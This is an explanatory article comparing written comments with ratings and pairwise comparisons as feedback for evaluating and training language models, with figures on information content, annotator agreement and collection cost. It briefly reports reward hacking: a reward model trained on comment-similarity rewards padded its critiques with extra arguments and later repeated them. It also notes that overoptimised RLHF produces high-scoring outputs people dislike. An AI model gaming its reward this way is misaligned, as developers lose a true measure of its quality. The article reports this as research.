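# Natural-language feedback for evaluating language models: where it helps and where it fails

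## What is natural-language feedback?

Natural-language feedback is a person's judgement of a language model's output, written or spoken in their own words. Developers need to know how well a model does tasks such as answering a question or summarising an article. Traditional automatic measures are a poor guide because they mostly count the words an output shares with a reference text, and so overlook paraphrase. Developers therefore ask people to judge the outputs. A person can give a rating, which is a number or grade for one output, or a ranking, which orders two or more outputs by quality. A ranking of exactly two outputs is called a pairwise comparison and is the most common form of feedback in training. A person can also describe in words what is good or bad about an output, and a single piece of this feedback is called a comment.

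### The definition and an example

Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of work that uses human feedback to improve text generation, treat all these formats as cases of one thing. Feedback in their definition is a function h that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns an element of a feedback space F:

h : X × Y₁ × … × Yₙ → F

Here X is the set of possible inputs (such as articles), each Y is a set of possible outputs (such as summaries), and F is the set of all feedback the person may give. The formats differ in F and in the number of outputs n. For a rating, n is 1 and F is a set of numbers, such as 0 and 1 for bad and good, or 1 to 5 for stars. For a ranking, F is the set of all possible orderings of the n outputs, including ties if they are allowed. The survey doesn't specify F for comments, but the definition extends easily to them, with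 F as the set of all texts.

One of the survey's examples shows the difference. An article argues that artificial intelligence could transform industries but raises ethical concerns that need attention. A model summarises the article as "AI can change industries," and the comment on this summary is "Misses the ethical concerns." Fernandes and colleagues also list partial scores for the summary, 1 for fluency and 0.7 for relevance, but no overall rating or ranking. Suppose the commenter also gives this summary (A) 2 out of 5 and prefers a rival summary (B) that mentions ethics.

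| Format | What the reader judges | Feedback space F | The judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Summary A | Whole numbers from 1 to 5 | 2 |
| Ranking | Summaries A and B | A > B or B > A | B > A |
| Comment | Summary A | All texts | "Misses the ethical concerns." |

The opinion is the same in each row. Someone who sees only the 2 cannot tell whether the summary was false, clumsy or incomplete, and someone who sees only B > A cannot even tell whether A was bad, since both summaries might be excellent. The size of F limits how much information a judgement can convey. A choice between two orderings carries at most 1 bit, a five-point rating at most about 2.3 bits, and a full ranking of four outputs, which has 24 possible orders, under 5 bits. A comment has no such limit, though one like "Bad summary" adds very little to a low rating.

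Fernandes and colleagues admit that their function h is a simplification, since two people may give contradictory feedback on the same output and a single h cannot represent both. Several formats also fall between a single number and free text, including separate scores for different aspects of the output, small corrections to it, and the scheme in which professional translators label each error by type and severity.

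### Three uses of feedback

Developers collect feedback to find out what is wrong with an output, to measure which of two models is better, or to train a model. A feedback format can work for one of these purposes but not another.

Comments are more useful than scores for diagnosing a model's failures. A column of 2s shows a developer that something is wrong, but a comment such as "Misses the ethical concerns" also shows where to look. The developer can then check whether the model habitually drops the second half of an argument of the form "useful, but risky".

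Ratings and pairwise comparisons are better suited than natural-language feedback to comparing models. Suppose two models each summarise the same 500 articles. Ratings give an average for each model, and pairwise comparisons give a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's output, with ties counting half. A thousand written comments give neither. Someone must first code the comments, or sort them into a fixed set of categories, and the counts still do not establish which model is better. If one model draws forty complaints about omissions and the other sixty about length, the better model depends on how much each fault matters.

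Feedback used in training has to be "optimizable", as Fernandes and colleagues put it. The simplest way to optimise is to search for the model parameters θ that make the average of h(x, M_θ(x)) as high as possible, where M_θ(x) is the model's output for the input x. This works only if h returns numbers, because comments such as "Misses the ethical concerns" and "Too long" can't be averaged. Developers can instead train the model to predict the comment f from the input x and output y, which means raising the probability p(f | x, y), or to produce an output y given the input and a comment, which means raising p(y | x, f). They can also have a model revise its first attempt using the comment and then train on the revised version, called a refinement.

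### Annotators, reward models and judges

Annotators are the people who judge outputs for a developer or researcher. Some are experts, such as professional translators, and many are crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through an online platform. In *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn that most annotators are unfamiliar with the research they are contributing to, and that research teams therefore have to stay in touch with them to make sure they judge what the researchers meant to ask about.

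Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which different annotators give the same judgement on the same item. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) collected pairwise comparisons of summaries, and annotators agreed with one another on 70.0% of a selected set. This figure slightly overstates their agreement, because two people choosing at random would agree on half of such items. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two annotators, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement on chance. With chance at 50%, an agreement of 70% gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. For comments, agreement cannot be calculated until someone has decided when two differently worded texts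 count as the same judgement.

A reward model learns to predict human judgements, so that developers don't have to ask a person about every output. It usually learns from pairwise comparisons. The model gives each output a score r, and training raises log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over many pairs, where σ turns any number into a probability. If the preferred summary scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the predicted probability of that preference is σ(1), about 73%. In the running example, training would push the score of B above the score of A. The data don't include the reason for the preference, the missing ethical concerns, so the reward model can learn it only if many other pairs show the same pattern.

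In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train the language model on examples of good answers and train a reward model on human preferences. The language model then generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human opinion, training that pushes the scores too far produces outputs that score well but that people do not like. Developers therefore add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

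An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates a language model's output in place of a person. Jiang and colleagues trace the practice of using language models to supply training preferences to Constitutional AI, a method in which a model applies written principles of harmlessness. They regard such feedback as cheap and its quality problems as minor, and cite a study of summarisation and dialogue in which it reached or surpassed the human level, although it was more prone to invented content and incoherence. That result is encouraging for those two tasks, but an LLM judge's verdict is still a substitute for human opinion and needs to be checked against people's judgments on each new task.

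### From users' remarks to comparisons and back

Modern work on learning from comments began with dialogue systems. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) set up ten kinds of supervision for question answering. In most of them, a simulated teacher replied to an answer, for example by saying it was wrong, supplying the right one or giving a hint. The model learned by forward prediction, which means predicting the teacher's reply to a given answer. Without any reward signal, it answered 98% to 100% of test questions correctly on simple stories about who is in which room. A method that learned only from rewarded answers had nothing to learn from in this setting and scored between 20% and 29%. Weston's explanation is that a model can't predict whether the teacher will say "right" or "wrong" without some idea of the right answer. However, he scripted every reply from a handful of templates.

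In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) replaced the script with crowd workers, who saw the correct answers and responded in their own words to 10,000 answers about films. One wrote "Remember the question asked for a genre not name." Real language made the task much harder. The model's accuracy was 0.358 when it learned from the comments alone, 0.375 when it learned from a reward for every correct answer, and about 0.44 when it learned from both. The chatbot in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) asked for comments itself. Whenever its conversation partner, again a crowd worker, seemed dissatisfied, it responded "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" The chatbot was tested on picking the right response from 20 candidates. Training on 60,000 of the replies raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 37.8% when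 it had few human conversations to learn from, but by only about one percentage point when it had many. In a sample of 200 replies, 53% stated the line that the chatbot should have used. Those replies are closer to demonstrations than to judgements, and in practice the two are often hard to tell apart.

Meanwhile, pairwise comparisons became the dominant form of feedback. According to Jiang and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues introduced RLHF in 2017 with a reward model that learned from qualitative human preferences. Other groups applied the method to summarisation, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT and a parallel project by Bai and colleagues extended it to general-purpose assistants. Comparisons are quick to give, and a reward model turns them into the numerical reward that reinforcement learning requires. By 2023 Fernandes and colleagues found that developers optimised models mostly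 on rankings and ratings and made little use of other formats.

Interest in comments returned once models could follow written instructions, because a comment can serve as an instruction. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, argued that each comparison a person makes conveys little about human preferences, and had a model rewrite its summaries using just 100 comments that the researchers wrote themselves. Larger models were much better at using feedback. When asked to delete certain offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a version with about 6.7 billion. Later work relies more on models' ability to use text. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to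 generate responses conditioned on verbal feedback, without converting the feedback into scores. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeats the argument that comparisons convey little information and points to methods that use textual feedback to improve a system without changing the model's parameters.

### The trade-off between formats

Fernandes and colleagues write in the preprint of their survey, *Bridging the Gap* (2023), that simpler feedback formats are often easier to collect and use, but contain less information and may miss what a developer needs to improve the system. Jiang and colleagues divide feedback slightly differently. Some feedback describes relations between outputs, which people express naturally but which convey less. Other feedback, including ratings and comments, describes properties of a single output, which convey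 more but are harder to collect. A comparison, they note, omits how strong the preference is and the reasons for it; a rating can show its strength, and a comment can give both its strength and the reasons.

Feedback that is easy to use is not always easy to give. A rating is trivial to use, but Fernandes and colleagues think that reducing a complex output to one number can be a hard and ill-defined task for annotators, and they consider rankings easier to collect. Comments may be easier to give than to use. The preprint cites research in which people preferred giving richer feedback to assigning labels, which suggests that annotators may not mind writing comments, although it doesn't show how long the comments take to write. The greater difficulty used to be the developer's, because there was no good way to use free text in training. Models that can act on a comment have made that easier,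 but they help much less when a developer wants to know which of two models is better and still has to turn many comments into a verdict.

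## What does a comment tell that a score or ranking leaves out?

Comments might be richer than ratings and rankings (one comment conveys more information than one rating or ranking), more flexible (annotators can raise faults that nobody anticipated) or more comprehensive (they cover everything that matters about an output). The case for richness is by far the strongest, but it depends on the details of a comment, not on the general kind of fault it describes.

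### Richness in bits

A pairwise comparison can carry at most 1 bit of information, a five-point rating 2.32 bits and a ranking of four outputs 4.58 bits. These limits are the base-2 logarithms of the number of possible judgements, and real judgements carry less. A rating reaches 2.32 bits only if annotators use all five grades equally often, and a comparison reaches 1 bit only if annotators make no mistakes.

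The annotators who worked for Scheurer and colleagues agreed on 70% of comparisons. Suppose that one summary in each pair really is better, and that every annotator picks the wrong one with probability e, independently of the others and equally often in either direction. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.70

This gives an e of about 0.18. The information that one comparison carries about which summary is better is then

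1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≈ 0.31 bits,

less than a third of the ceiling. The annotators also agreed with the researchers 81% of the time, which fits an error rate of 18% or 19% if the researchers were nearly always right. Both figures come from only 17 people judging 10 posts, and the result depends on the assumptions. If annotators tend to go wrong on the same difficult pairs, they agree more often than their accuracy warrants, and a comparison carries even less than 0.31 bits. If they disagree because they want different things from a summary, nobody has made an error, and each comparison carries a full bit about one person's taste.

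The same project collected comments on 5,000 model-written summaries of Reddit posts, and annotators ticked a box for the kind of fault they had described. In 77% of cases it was coverage, meaning that the summary left out something important. Another 16% of comments concerned accuracy, 5% coherence and 2% something else. If a developer keeps only the category, the information left in a comment is

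−(0.77 log₂ 0.77 + 0.16 log₂ 0.16 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.02 log₂ 0.02) ≈ 1.04 bits,

about as much as an error-free comparison. The commonest label, "coverage", conveys just 0.38 bits because it is so predictable. That predictability probably owes something to the set-up. The instructions gave most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post, and the model's summaries were short. They averaged 29 tokens (words or parts of words), against 41 for the ideal summaries that the annotators wrote themselves.

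So a comment's advantage has to come from its specifics. Suppose a summary omits one of a post's sixteen points, and each is equally likely to be the missing one. If a comment identifies that point, coding the comment as "coverage" discards 4 bits of information. A comment's length is a poor guide to how much it conveys, since "Misses the ethical concerns" and "There is nothing here about ethics" differ in length but have the same content. Comments can also be wrong, so 4 bits is an upper limit, as 1 bit is for a comparison.

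### When richer feedback speeds up learning

More information per judgement doesn't always speed up learning, and Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) work out when it does in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In their setting, a learner repeatedly chooses an action, such as an answer to a problem, and reads text about it. Each action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The aim is to keep regret low, meaning the total gap between the best possible reward and the rewards the learner earned.

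The learner considers a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis η describes the problem fully enough to determine the reward r_η(a) of every action a and the feedback that action would receive. For a film recommender, a hypothesis might describe what the user likes to watch. A function called a verifier returns a loss ℓ(a, o, η) of 0 if hypothesis η is consistent with feedback o on action a, and a penalty of up to 1 if it isn't. For example, a learner who bets on heads and reads "match" can rule out the hypothesis that the coin never lands heads, but not that the coin is fair.

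Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its transfer eluder dimension. An action a depends on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ, to within a tolerance ε, if the following holds for every pair of hypotheses η and η′:

Σᵢ (E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ)) ≤ ε²  implies  |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε

Here O is the feedback that would appear if η′ were true, and ℓ_min is the lowest expected loss that any hypothesis could achieve on that feedback. An action a depends on the earlier actions if, whenever feedback on them cannot separate two hypotheses, the two must roughly agree about the reward of a. Otherwise, a is independent of the earlier actions, and the learner may still be wrong about its reward. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each one is independent of those before it (for some tolerance of at least ε). If the dimension is small, feedback on a few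 actions settles the rewards of all the others.

In their main example, a problem takes L steps to solve, each step has |S| candidates, and there is a reward only when every step is correct. The table's last column applies their results to five steps with ten candidates each, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback on an attempt | Dimension grows as | Five steps, ten candidates each |
|---|---|---|
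| Whether the whole solution is correct | \|S\|ᴸ | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | \|S\| × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The full correct solution | constant | 1 |

A learner told only "right" or "wrong" may have to try every combination. If it knows where the first error is, it can solve the steps in order, with at most ten attempts for each. Measuring the feedback in bits explains the size of the gap. A random first attempt succeeds once in 100,000 times, so "wrong" is almost certain in advance and the verdict conveys about 0.0002 bits out of a possible 1. The position of the first error in the same attempt conveys about 0.52 bits.

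A rating that counted the correct steps before the first error would work as well as a comment pointing to that error, because the advantage comes from locating the fault. But a rating can locate a fault only if someone has numbered the places where faults can occur. That is possible for a five-step proof but hard for a summary or an essay, where it is more practical to describe the location in words.

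Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from comments is no harder, by this measure, than learning from rewards if the comments are "discriminative", meaning that feedback on an action helps to tell apart any two hypotheses that imply different rewards for it. Many real comments don't meet this condition. For example, "Misses the ethical concerns" fits both an otherwise excellent summary and an otherwise dreadful one. Such comments may still be useful. If the feedback names the best action, the problem is trivial, even though the other rewards can remain unknown and the transfer eluder dimension can be infinite. As Xu and colleagues point out, the dimension therefore gives no lower limit on difficulty.

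The theory also assumes that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that, on average, no hypothesis fits it better than the true one. An annotator who occasionally misreads a summary does no lasting harm. But if an annotator always complains about length when the real fault is accuracy, the learner will reach the wrong hypothesis however many comments it reads. Xu and colleagues can relax the assumption for small errors, but not for a consistent bias like this.

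The learner must also be able to interpret a comment, and it is unclear how well language models can. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, say that models often struggle to learn from corrections within a conversation. They trained models to learn from such corrections, using dialogues with a teacher model that had information the learner lacked, such as the right answer.

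Xu and colleagues designed an algorithm, HELiX, that discards hypotheses when feedback contradicts them. If the remaining hypotheses agree on a best action, it takes that action. Otherwise, it tries the action with the most optimistic predicted reward. Its regret over T rounds grows at most as T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension (up to slower-growing factors), whereas √T is standard for learning from rewards. The bound is weaker because the analysis assumes so little about the verifier. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, a version built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat a simpler method that proposed one hypothesis and one action at a time. Both methods read feedback from the game, so the experiment compares two ways of using feedback. It does not test whether people's comments would beat people's scores by anything like the margin in the table, and that question remains open.

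### The same choice for different reasons

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe each output by a list of qualities z, such as accuracy and length, and each judgement by a list of weights w showing how much each quality counts. The overall judgement is the weighted sum w·z. People with quite different weights can prefer the same output, so a preference alone doesn't reveal the reasons for it.

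Wang and colleagues studied generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before choosing one. They measured how often these models made the same choice as a human but for different reasons. Developers usually train such models only on whether the choice matches the human preference, and a model that guesses will be right half the time. The public dataset HelpSteer3 contains human comments as well as preferences, so the researchers could also compare reasons. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether each critique resembled the human comment.

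| Model | Correct choices whose critique was unlike the human comment |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.62% |
| RM-R1, a reward model with 7 billion parameters | 44.24% |

In one example, an annotator compared two responses about the causes of the French Revolution and preferred A because B contained historical inaccuracies. The model also chose A, but its comment described both responses as factually correct and praised A's structure. Such mismatches in reasoning were very rare on mathematics problems, since an invalid derivation seldom leads to the right answer when many answers are possible.

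Wang and colleagues call the mismatched critiques flawed, but the percentages measure only how far the critiques differ from the human comment, as judged by Gemini. If a model chose A for a good reason that the annotator didn't mention, its critique would count as flawed. Gemini judged its own critiques as well as the other models'.

The similarity score compares key arguments, those strong enough to decide the choice by themselves. The judge lists the key arguments in the human's comment and the model's critique, then counts the matches. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same response. Precision P is the share of the model's arguments that match, recall R is the share of the human's arguments that match, and the similarity score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). In training, a critique passes if its F1 is above 0.5. If the human makes two arguments and the model makes three,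 two matches give an F1 of 0.8 and a pass, while one match gives 0.4 and a fail. The rule can be harsh when the human's comment identifies a fatal error, because the judge then counts only that error on the human side. A critique that finds the error and adds two other key arguments has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is exactly 0.5 and it fails.

The researchers checked the measure on 49 critiques that they had labelled correct or incorrect by hand. Gemini's similarity scores agreed with 45 of the labels (92%), but with so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%. An error rate of 8% cannot explain all of Gemini's 26% mismatch rate, but an error rate of 19% could explain most of it if every error were a false mismatch. The ordering of the three models is therefore more believable than the exact percentages.

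This small test gives direct evidence that human comments help models judge critiques. Without a human comment for reference, Gemini's verdicts on the same critiques were right only 73% of the time. The smaller GPT-5 mini improved from 49% to 86% when it could compare a critique with the human comment.

### What training on the reasons adds

Wang and colleagues then used the human comments in training. A reward model received 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus of up to 1 for a right choice whose critique passed the similarity test, which GPT-5 mini judged. In a first experiment on HelpSteer3 alone, after about 70 of 150 steps, two small models trained this way overtook versions trained only on choices and stayed ahead.

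The main experiment used 164,062 pairs of responses, only 36,255 of which had human comments. For the rest, a second model predicted how well each critique would have matched a comment, and the researchers kept updating this model during training. They also trained a comparison model with 7 billion parameters on the same data without the bonus for critiques. It averaged 61.6% accuracy over seven benchmarks. The model trained with the bonus did better on every benchmark, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Its seven scores average 63.4%, though the paper's printed average is 64.8%.

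That gain is consistent but small. An existing reward model of similar size, which outputs only a number, averaged 68.7% on the same benchmarks. This is not a fair test of comments, because that model had a different starting point and different training data, but it suggests that other design choices matter more than the bonus. The bonus changed the critiques more noticeably. With it, the model used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 without it, and wrote "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

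The better reward model also produced a better language model. The researchers trained the same language model once with each reward model. Four LLM judges, and no humans, compared the two versions, and the one trained on comments had an average win rate of 56.5%. Its answers were shorter, so a bias toward long answers doesn't explain the result.

The extra information in comments is easy to lose in training. When half of the HelpSteer3 pairs used human comments and the other half used only choices, with no second model to fill the gap, the reward model did worse than it did with no comments. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the two standards of reward. A model can also exploit a reward computed from comments, much as it exploits any other reward. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, the model listed as many arguments as it could, which raised the chance of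 a match. When they rewarded F1 instead, it eventually began repeating the same critique, and they had to instruct the judge to give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

### Flexibility

A rating scale or rubric limits annotators to criteria that someone chose in advance. But *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people often don't know all their criteria until they have seen some outputs. The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. A language model proposes criteria, the developer edits them and gives some outputs a thumbs up or down, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades.

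Nine practitioners who use language models in their work tried EvalGen on a task adapted from a real application. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Even those who graded some outputs before writing any criteria kept refining their criteria afterwards, and some participants went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before judging the outputs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people and one task. The participants also graded with a thumbs up or down instead of written comments, so although the study shows that new criteria emerge as people read outputs, it doesn't show that comments would capture them.

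Wang and colleagues similarly argue that reward models that rely on preset criteria suit tasks with clear rules, such as writing database queries, but fail in open-ended dialogue or role-play, where the criteria that matter vary from case to case.

When annotators commented freely on summaries, they made few complaints that a simple rubric would have missed. Scheurer and colleagues placed almost no restrictions on how annotators wrote, yet 98% of the comments fell under coverage, accuracy or coherence, the three headings in the instructions. The headings are broad, and reading them may have led annotators to look for faults of those kinds. Still, people know the common faults of summaries well, and the freedom to raise something unexpected added little there. It should be more useful on a new task, for which nobody has yet written a good list of faults.

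Drift is also a problem for comments. If annotators discover a criterion at the fiftieth output, they wrote their first forty-nine comments without it. They can go back and change a thumbs up or down in a second, but they would have to rewrite a comment.

### Comprehensiveness

The claim that comments are comprehensive has the weakest support. Scheurer and colleagues report that 92% of comments covered all the important shortcomings of the summary, according to the annotators who wrote them. But the instructions asked annotators to describe only the "single, most important shortcoming", as briefly as possible. The 92% is probably the share who answered "no" to a later question in the same task, which asked whether they wanted to mention any other important shortcoming.

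The figure therefore depends on the annotators' opinion of their own work, and an annotator who overlooked a fault would also answer "no". The texts are also about 29 tokens long, which leaves little room for a second serious fault. A long report or a computer program could have dozens, too many to list in a comment of about 20 tokens, the usual length in this dataset.

An incomplete comment can still be useful. In the five-step problem that Xu and colleagues analyse, most of the benefit comes from identifying the first error precisely, as long as the learner can try again and receive another comment. But a developer who reads comments to find out what is wrong with a model usually gets only one per output, and learns nothing from it about the faults the annotator left out.

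## What does it cost to collect comments?

Asking several people to comment on each output would catch more of its faults, but comments are slow to write. When outputs are short, a comment takes an annotator about three times as long as a pairwise comparison. The gap should shrink as outputs get longer, because an annotator has to read two outputs to compare them but only one to comment on it.

### Three tasks, timed

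Scheurer and colleagues timed the same 31 annotators on three tasks. For each Reddit post, an annotator chose between two summaries, wrote a comment on a third, and then wrote an ideal summary. The researchers selected the annotators through the data-labelling company Surge AI, timed them on 200 posts, and ignored any time under 20 seconds or over 420 seconds.

| Task | Average time | Number in 100 hours | Cost in comparisons |
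|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 61.5 seconds | 5,850 | 1 |
| Comment | 182.5 seconds | 1,970 | 3.0 |
| Ideal summary | 195.5 seconds | 1,840 | 3.2 |

A comment therefore has to be as useful as about three comparisons to be worth collecting. Under the assumptions that gave 0.31 bits for one comparison, three comparisons carry about 0.9 bits, slightly less than a comment's category alone. But information about which of two summaries is better can't simply replace information about what is wrong with one of them, so how many comparisons a comment is worth depends on what the developer wants to know.

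Given the standard errors alone, the ratio of three could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 3.5. The cut-offs probably make it too low, because the seven-minute limit is likely to exclude more comments than comparisons, and the 20-second minimum is likely to exclude more comparisons than comments. Scheurer and colleagues also don't say which task's time included reading the post, which annotators did before making the comparison. If they spent 30 of the comparison's 61.5 seconds reading, a comment collected on its own would take 212.5 seconds, or 3.5 times as long as a comparison.

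The dataset and the human evaluations together cost about $40,000. Spread over the 5,000 posts in the training set, that is $8 per post for all three tasks. Dividing the $8 by the share of time each task took gives about $3.30 for a comment and $1.10 for a comparison. The actual costs must have been lower, since the $40,000 also paid for the evaluations.

### Why a comment costs almost as much as a rewrite

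The comments averaged 20 tokens and the ideal summaries 41, yet the comments took only 13 seconds less to write, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Scheurer and colleagues expected comments to be quicker because criticising work is usually easier than doing it, but that advantage may be small when the work is such a short summary.

Typing takes up little of the time. Twenty tokens are about 15 words, which take some 20 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. Annotators must have spent most of the three minutes reading the summary, checking it against the post, and deciding which fault mattered most and how to describe it. By the time they wrote the ideal summary, they knew the post well, had judged three attempts at summarising it, and could reuse parts of those attempts. Writing an ideal summary without this preparation would probably take longer.

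With long outputs, a comment should be far cheaper than a rewrite, since nobody can rewrite a 2,000-word report as quickly as they can criticise it. The cost relative to a comparison should fall too. Suppose an annotator needs r seconds to read one output, d seconds to reach a judgement and w seconds to write a comment. The times are then roughly:

- rating: r + d
- comparison: 2r + d
- comment: r + d + w

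A comment takes less time to collect than a comparison whenever r is greater than w, that is, when reading a second output takes longer than writing the comment. At 240 words a minute, a 2,000-word report takes 500 seconds to read. If d is 20 seconds and w is 150, a rating takes 520 seconds, a comment 670 and a comparison 1,020. The comment takes 29% longer than the rating and a third less time than the comparison.

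These figures are illustrative, not measured, and they assume that people don't write more about longer outputs. People may well write more, because a longer output has room for more faults.

### Written feedback at scale

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's public dataset of the same name, which more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries helped create. It has three comments on each of 81,642 responses, or about 245,000 in all. The comments are roughly five times as long as those on Reddit summaries. At 182.5 seconds per comment, they would have taken about 12,400 hours to write.

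Each comment had to be in English, with 2 to 10 sentences and 50 to 250 words. Annotators could check facts online but could not use language models. The recruiting companies required relevant qualifications, such as a degree, for science questions and software engineering experience for programming.

Comments also had to open with a fixed sentence saying that the response was not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. This sentence served as a five-point rating, which let the researchers check quality without comparing the texts. They collected comments from three to five people per response and kept the three whose ratings agreed most. If those three still differed widely, they dropped the response. Paying for five comments and keeping three adds two thirds to the cost. The rule also risks discarding a comment from the only annotator who noticed a serious fault, although when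 Wang and colleagues read some early comments, the outliers tended to be mistaken.

Quality control was harder for Scheurer and colleagues, whose comments had no such rating. They could check comparisons by calculating how often annotators agreed with them, but they had to read the comments to judge their quality.

The HelpSteer3 comments average 438 characters, or a little over 70 words, which is much closer to the minimum length than the maximum. A minimum length also doesn't guarantee that a comment identifies a fault. In the example Wang and colleagues give, three annotators comment on an answer about "tourism marriage". The first calls it mostly helpful and lists only its good points, and the third calls it perfectly helpful. Only the second criticizes it, saying some points are too generic to be worth including. When the researchers trained a model to imitate the comments, many of its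 comments also described a response without suggesting any improvement.

Comments on programming answers are 18% longer than those on general answers (519 characters compared with 438). Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators write more because they can point to concrete problems in a program, but the programming answers are also 21% longer. If comments generally grow with the output, the saving on long outputs will be smaller than in the example of the 2,000-word report. A typical general answer in HelpSteer3 takes a little over a minute to read, and the comment on it takes almost two minutes to type. On these figures, a comment would still cost more than a comparison, but much less than three times as much.

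In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated both responses in each pair on five scales, wrote a comment on each response, ranked the two, and justified the ranking in another 10 to 50 words, for a total of ten ratings and at least 110 words per pair. Scale AI, which recruited most of the annotators, sets pay by project, expertise and local living costs, so the same comment can cost quite different amounts.

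### Effort as a source of bias

Survey respondents skip questions more often when answering takes the effort of writing. In the American Trends Panel, an online panel of American adults, people skip an average of only 1% to 2% of closed questions, which offer fixed answers, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*. For open questions, which people answer in their own words, Asare-Marfo, who manages the panel, gives a range from 3% to just over 50%. Pew's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors*, a separate analysis of 30 open questions, found rates from 4% to 25%, with a median of 13%.

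People who skip open questions also differ from those who answer them. In the 30-question analysis, men answered more often than women, older adults more often than younger ones, White adults more often than Hispanic and Black adults, and more educated people more often than less educated ones. Republicans and Democrats had the same median, 13%. In *Open-Ended Survey Questions*, Miller and Lambert (2014) cite earlier research in which people were more likely to answer if they were fluent in the language or had more positive feelings.

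The size of the resulting error depends on how many people skip and how different they are. If a share m skips the question, the average among those who answer differs from the average for everyone by

m × (average of those who answer − average of those who skip).

Suppose 60% of the people who answer dislike a chatbot's tone, but only 40% of those who skip do. If 13% skip, the answers overstate the dislike by 2.6 percentage points, and if 50% skip, by 10 points. More answers from the same kinds of people would not reduce the error.

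Paid annotators usually can't skip a comment, but they can save effort by writing as little as the rules allow or by mentioning the fault that is easiest to describe. "Too long" takes two words, while explaining why the third step of a proof fails may take a paragraph. Comments would then overrepresent simple faults, and collecting more of them would not correct this. HelpSteer3 annotators who judged responses in Chinese, Korean and other languages had to comment in English, and their comments were the shortest, at 339 characters. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simpler questions that needed less fact-checking, but the effort of writing in a second language could also have contributed.

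HelpSteer3 also offers more direct evidence that effort affects judgement. A separate group of annotators edited the responses to fix the faults that the comments described. Early on, many ignored the comments and changed what they thought needed changing. When the researchers inspected these disagreements, they found that the commenters were right much more often. They suspect that editors avoided identifying faults that would mean more work for them, whereas commenters had no such reason to do so. The lengths of the edits fit this explanation, since deleting text is easier than writing it. In 3,274 cases with both a bad edit and a good one, the bad edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average, while the good edits lengthened it by 33. Developers who want honest criticism should therefore have different people write the comments and edit the responses.

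### Ways to cut the cost

Scheurer and colleagues kept comments short by asking for only the most important fault. This saves writing time but not reading time, so it makes more sense for a short summary than for a long report. An annotator who has spent eight minutes reading a report and found four faults could describe the other three in perhaps another minute or two. Even with short summaries, annotators called 8% of the comments incomplete, and these left out faults that the researchers had already paid someone to find.

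A developer who is paying for comparisons can ask annotators for a short reason with each one, as NVIDIA did. The annotators have already read both responses, so the developer pays extra only for the time spent writing. But because the reason explains why one response is better, annotators have little cause to mention a fault that both share. NVIDIA's separate comments avoid this problem because annotators had to judge each response without referring to the other.

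Speaking is faster than typing, but the time saved depends on the length of the comment. For a 15-word comment, it is at most about 20 seconds out of three minutes. For a 70-word comment, speaking at 150 words a minute instead of typing at 40 saves well over a minute. However, the transcript may contain errors and is probably less concise than a typed comment, since people can't revise a sentence after saying it. Lines of code and equations are also hard to quote aloud.

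When a comment is vague, a language model could ask the annotator what it means. If someone writes "This is confusing", the model can ask which sentence confused them, and the answer may contain the detail that makes a comment worth paying for. This costs less than a human interviewer, but each question takes up more of the annotator's time. The questions can also influence the answers. An annotator who is asked whether a summary was too long may agree without having noticed its length, and answers are harder to compare when annotators get different questions. Having a model write all the criticism would save annotators' time, but the result would no longer be human feedback.

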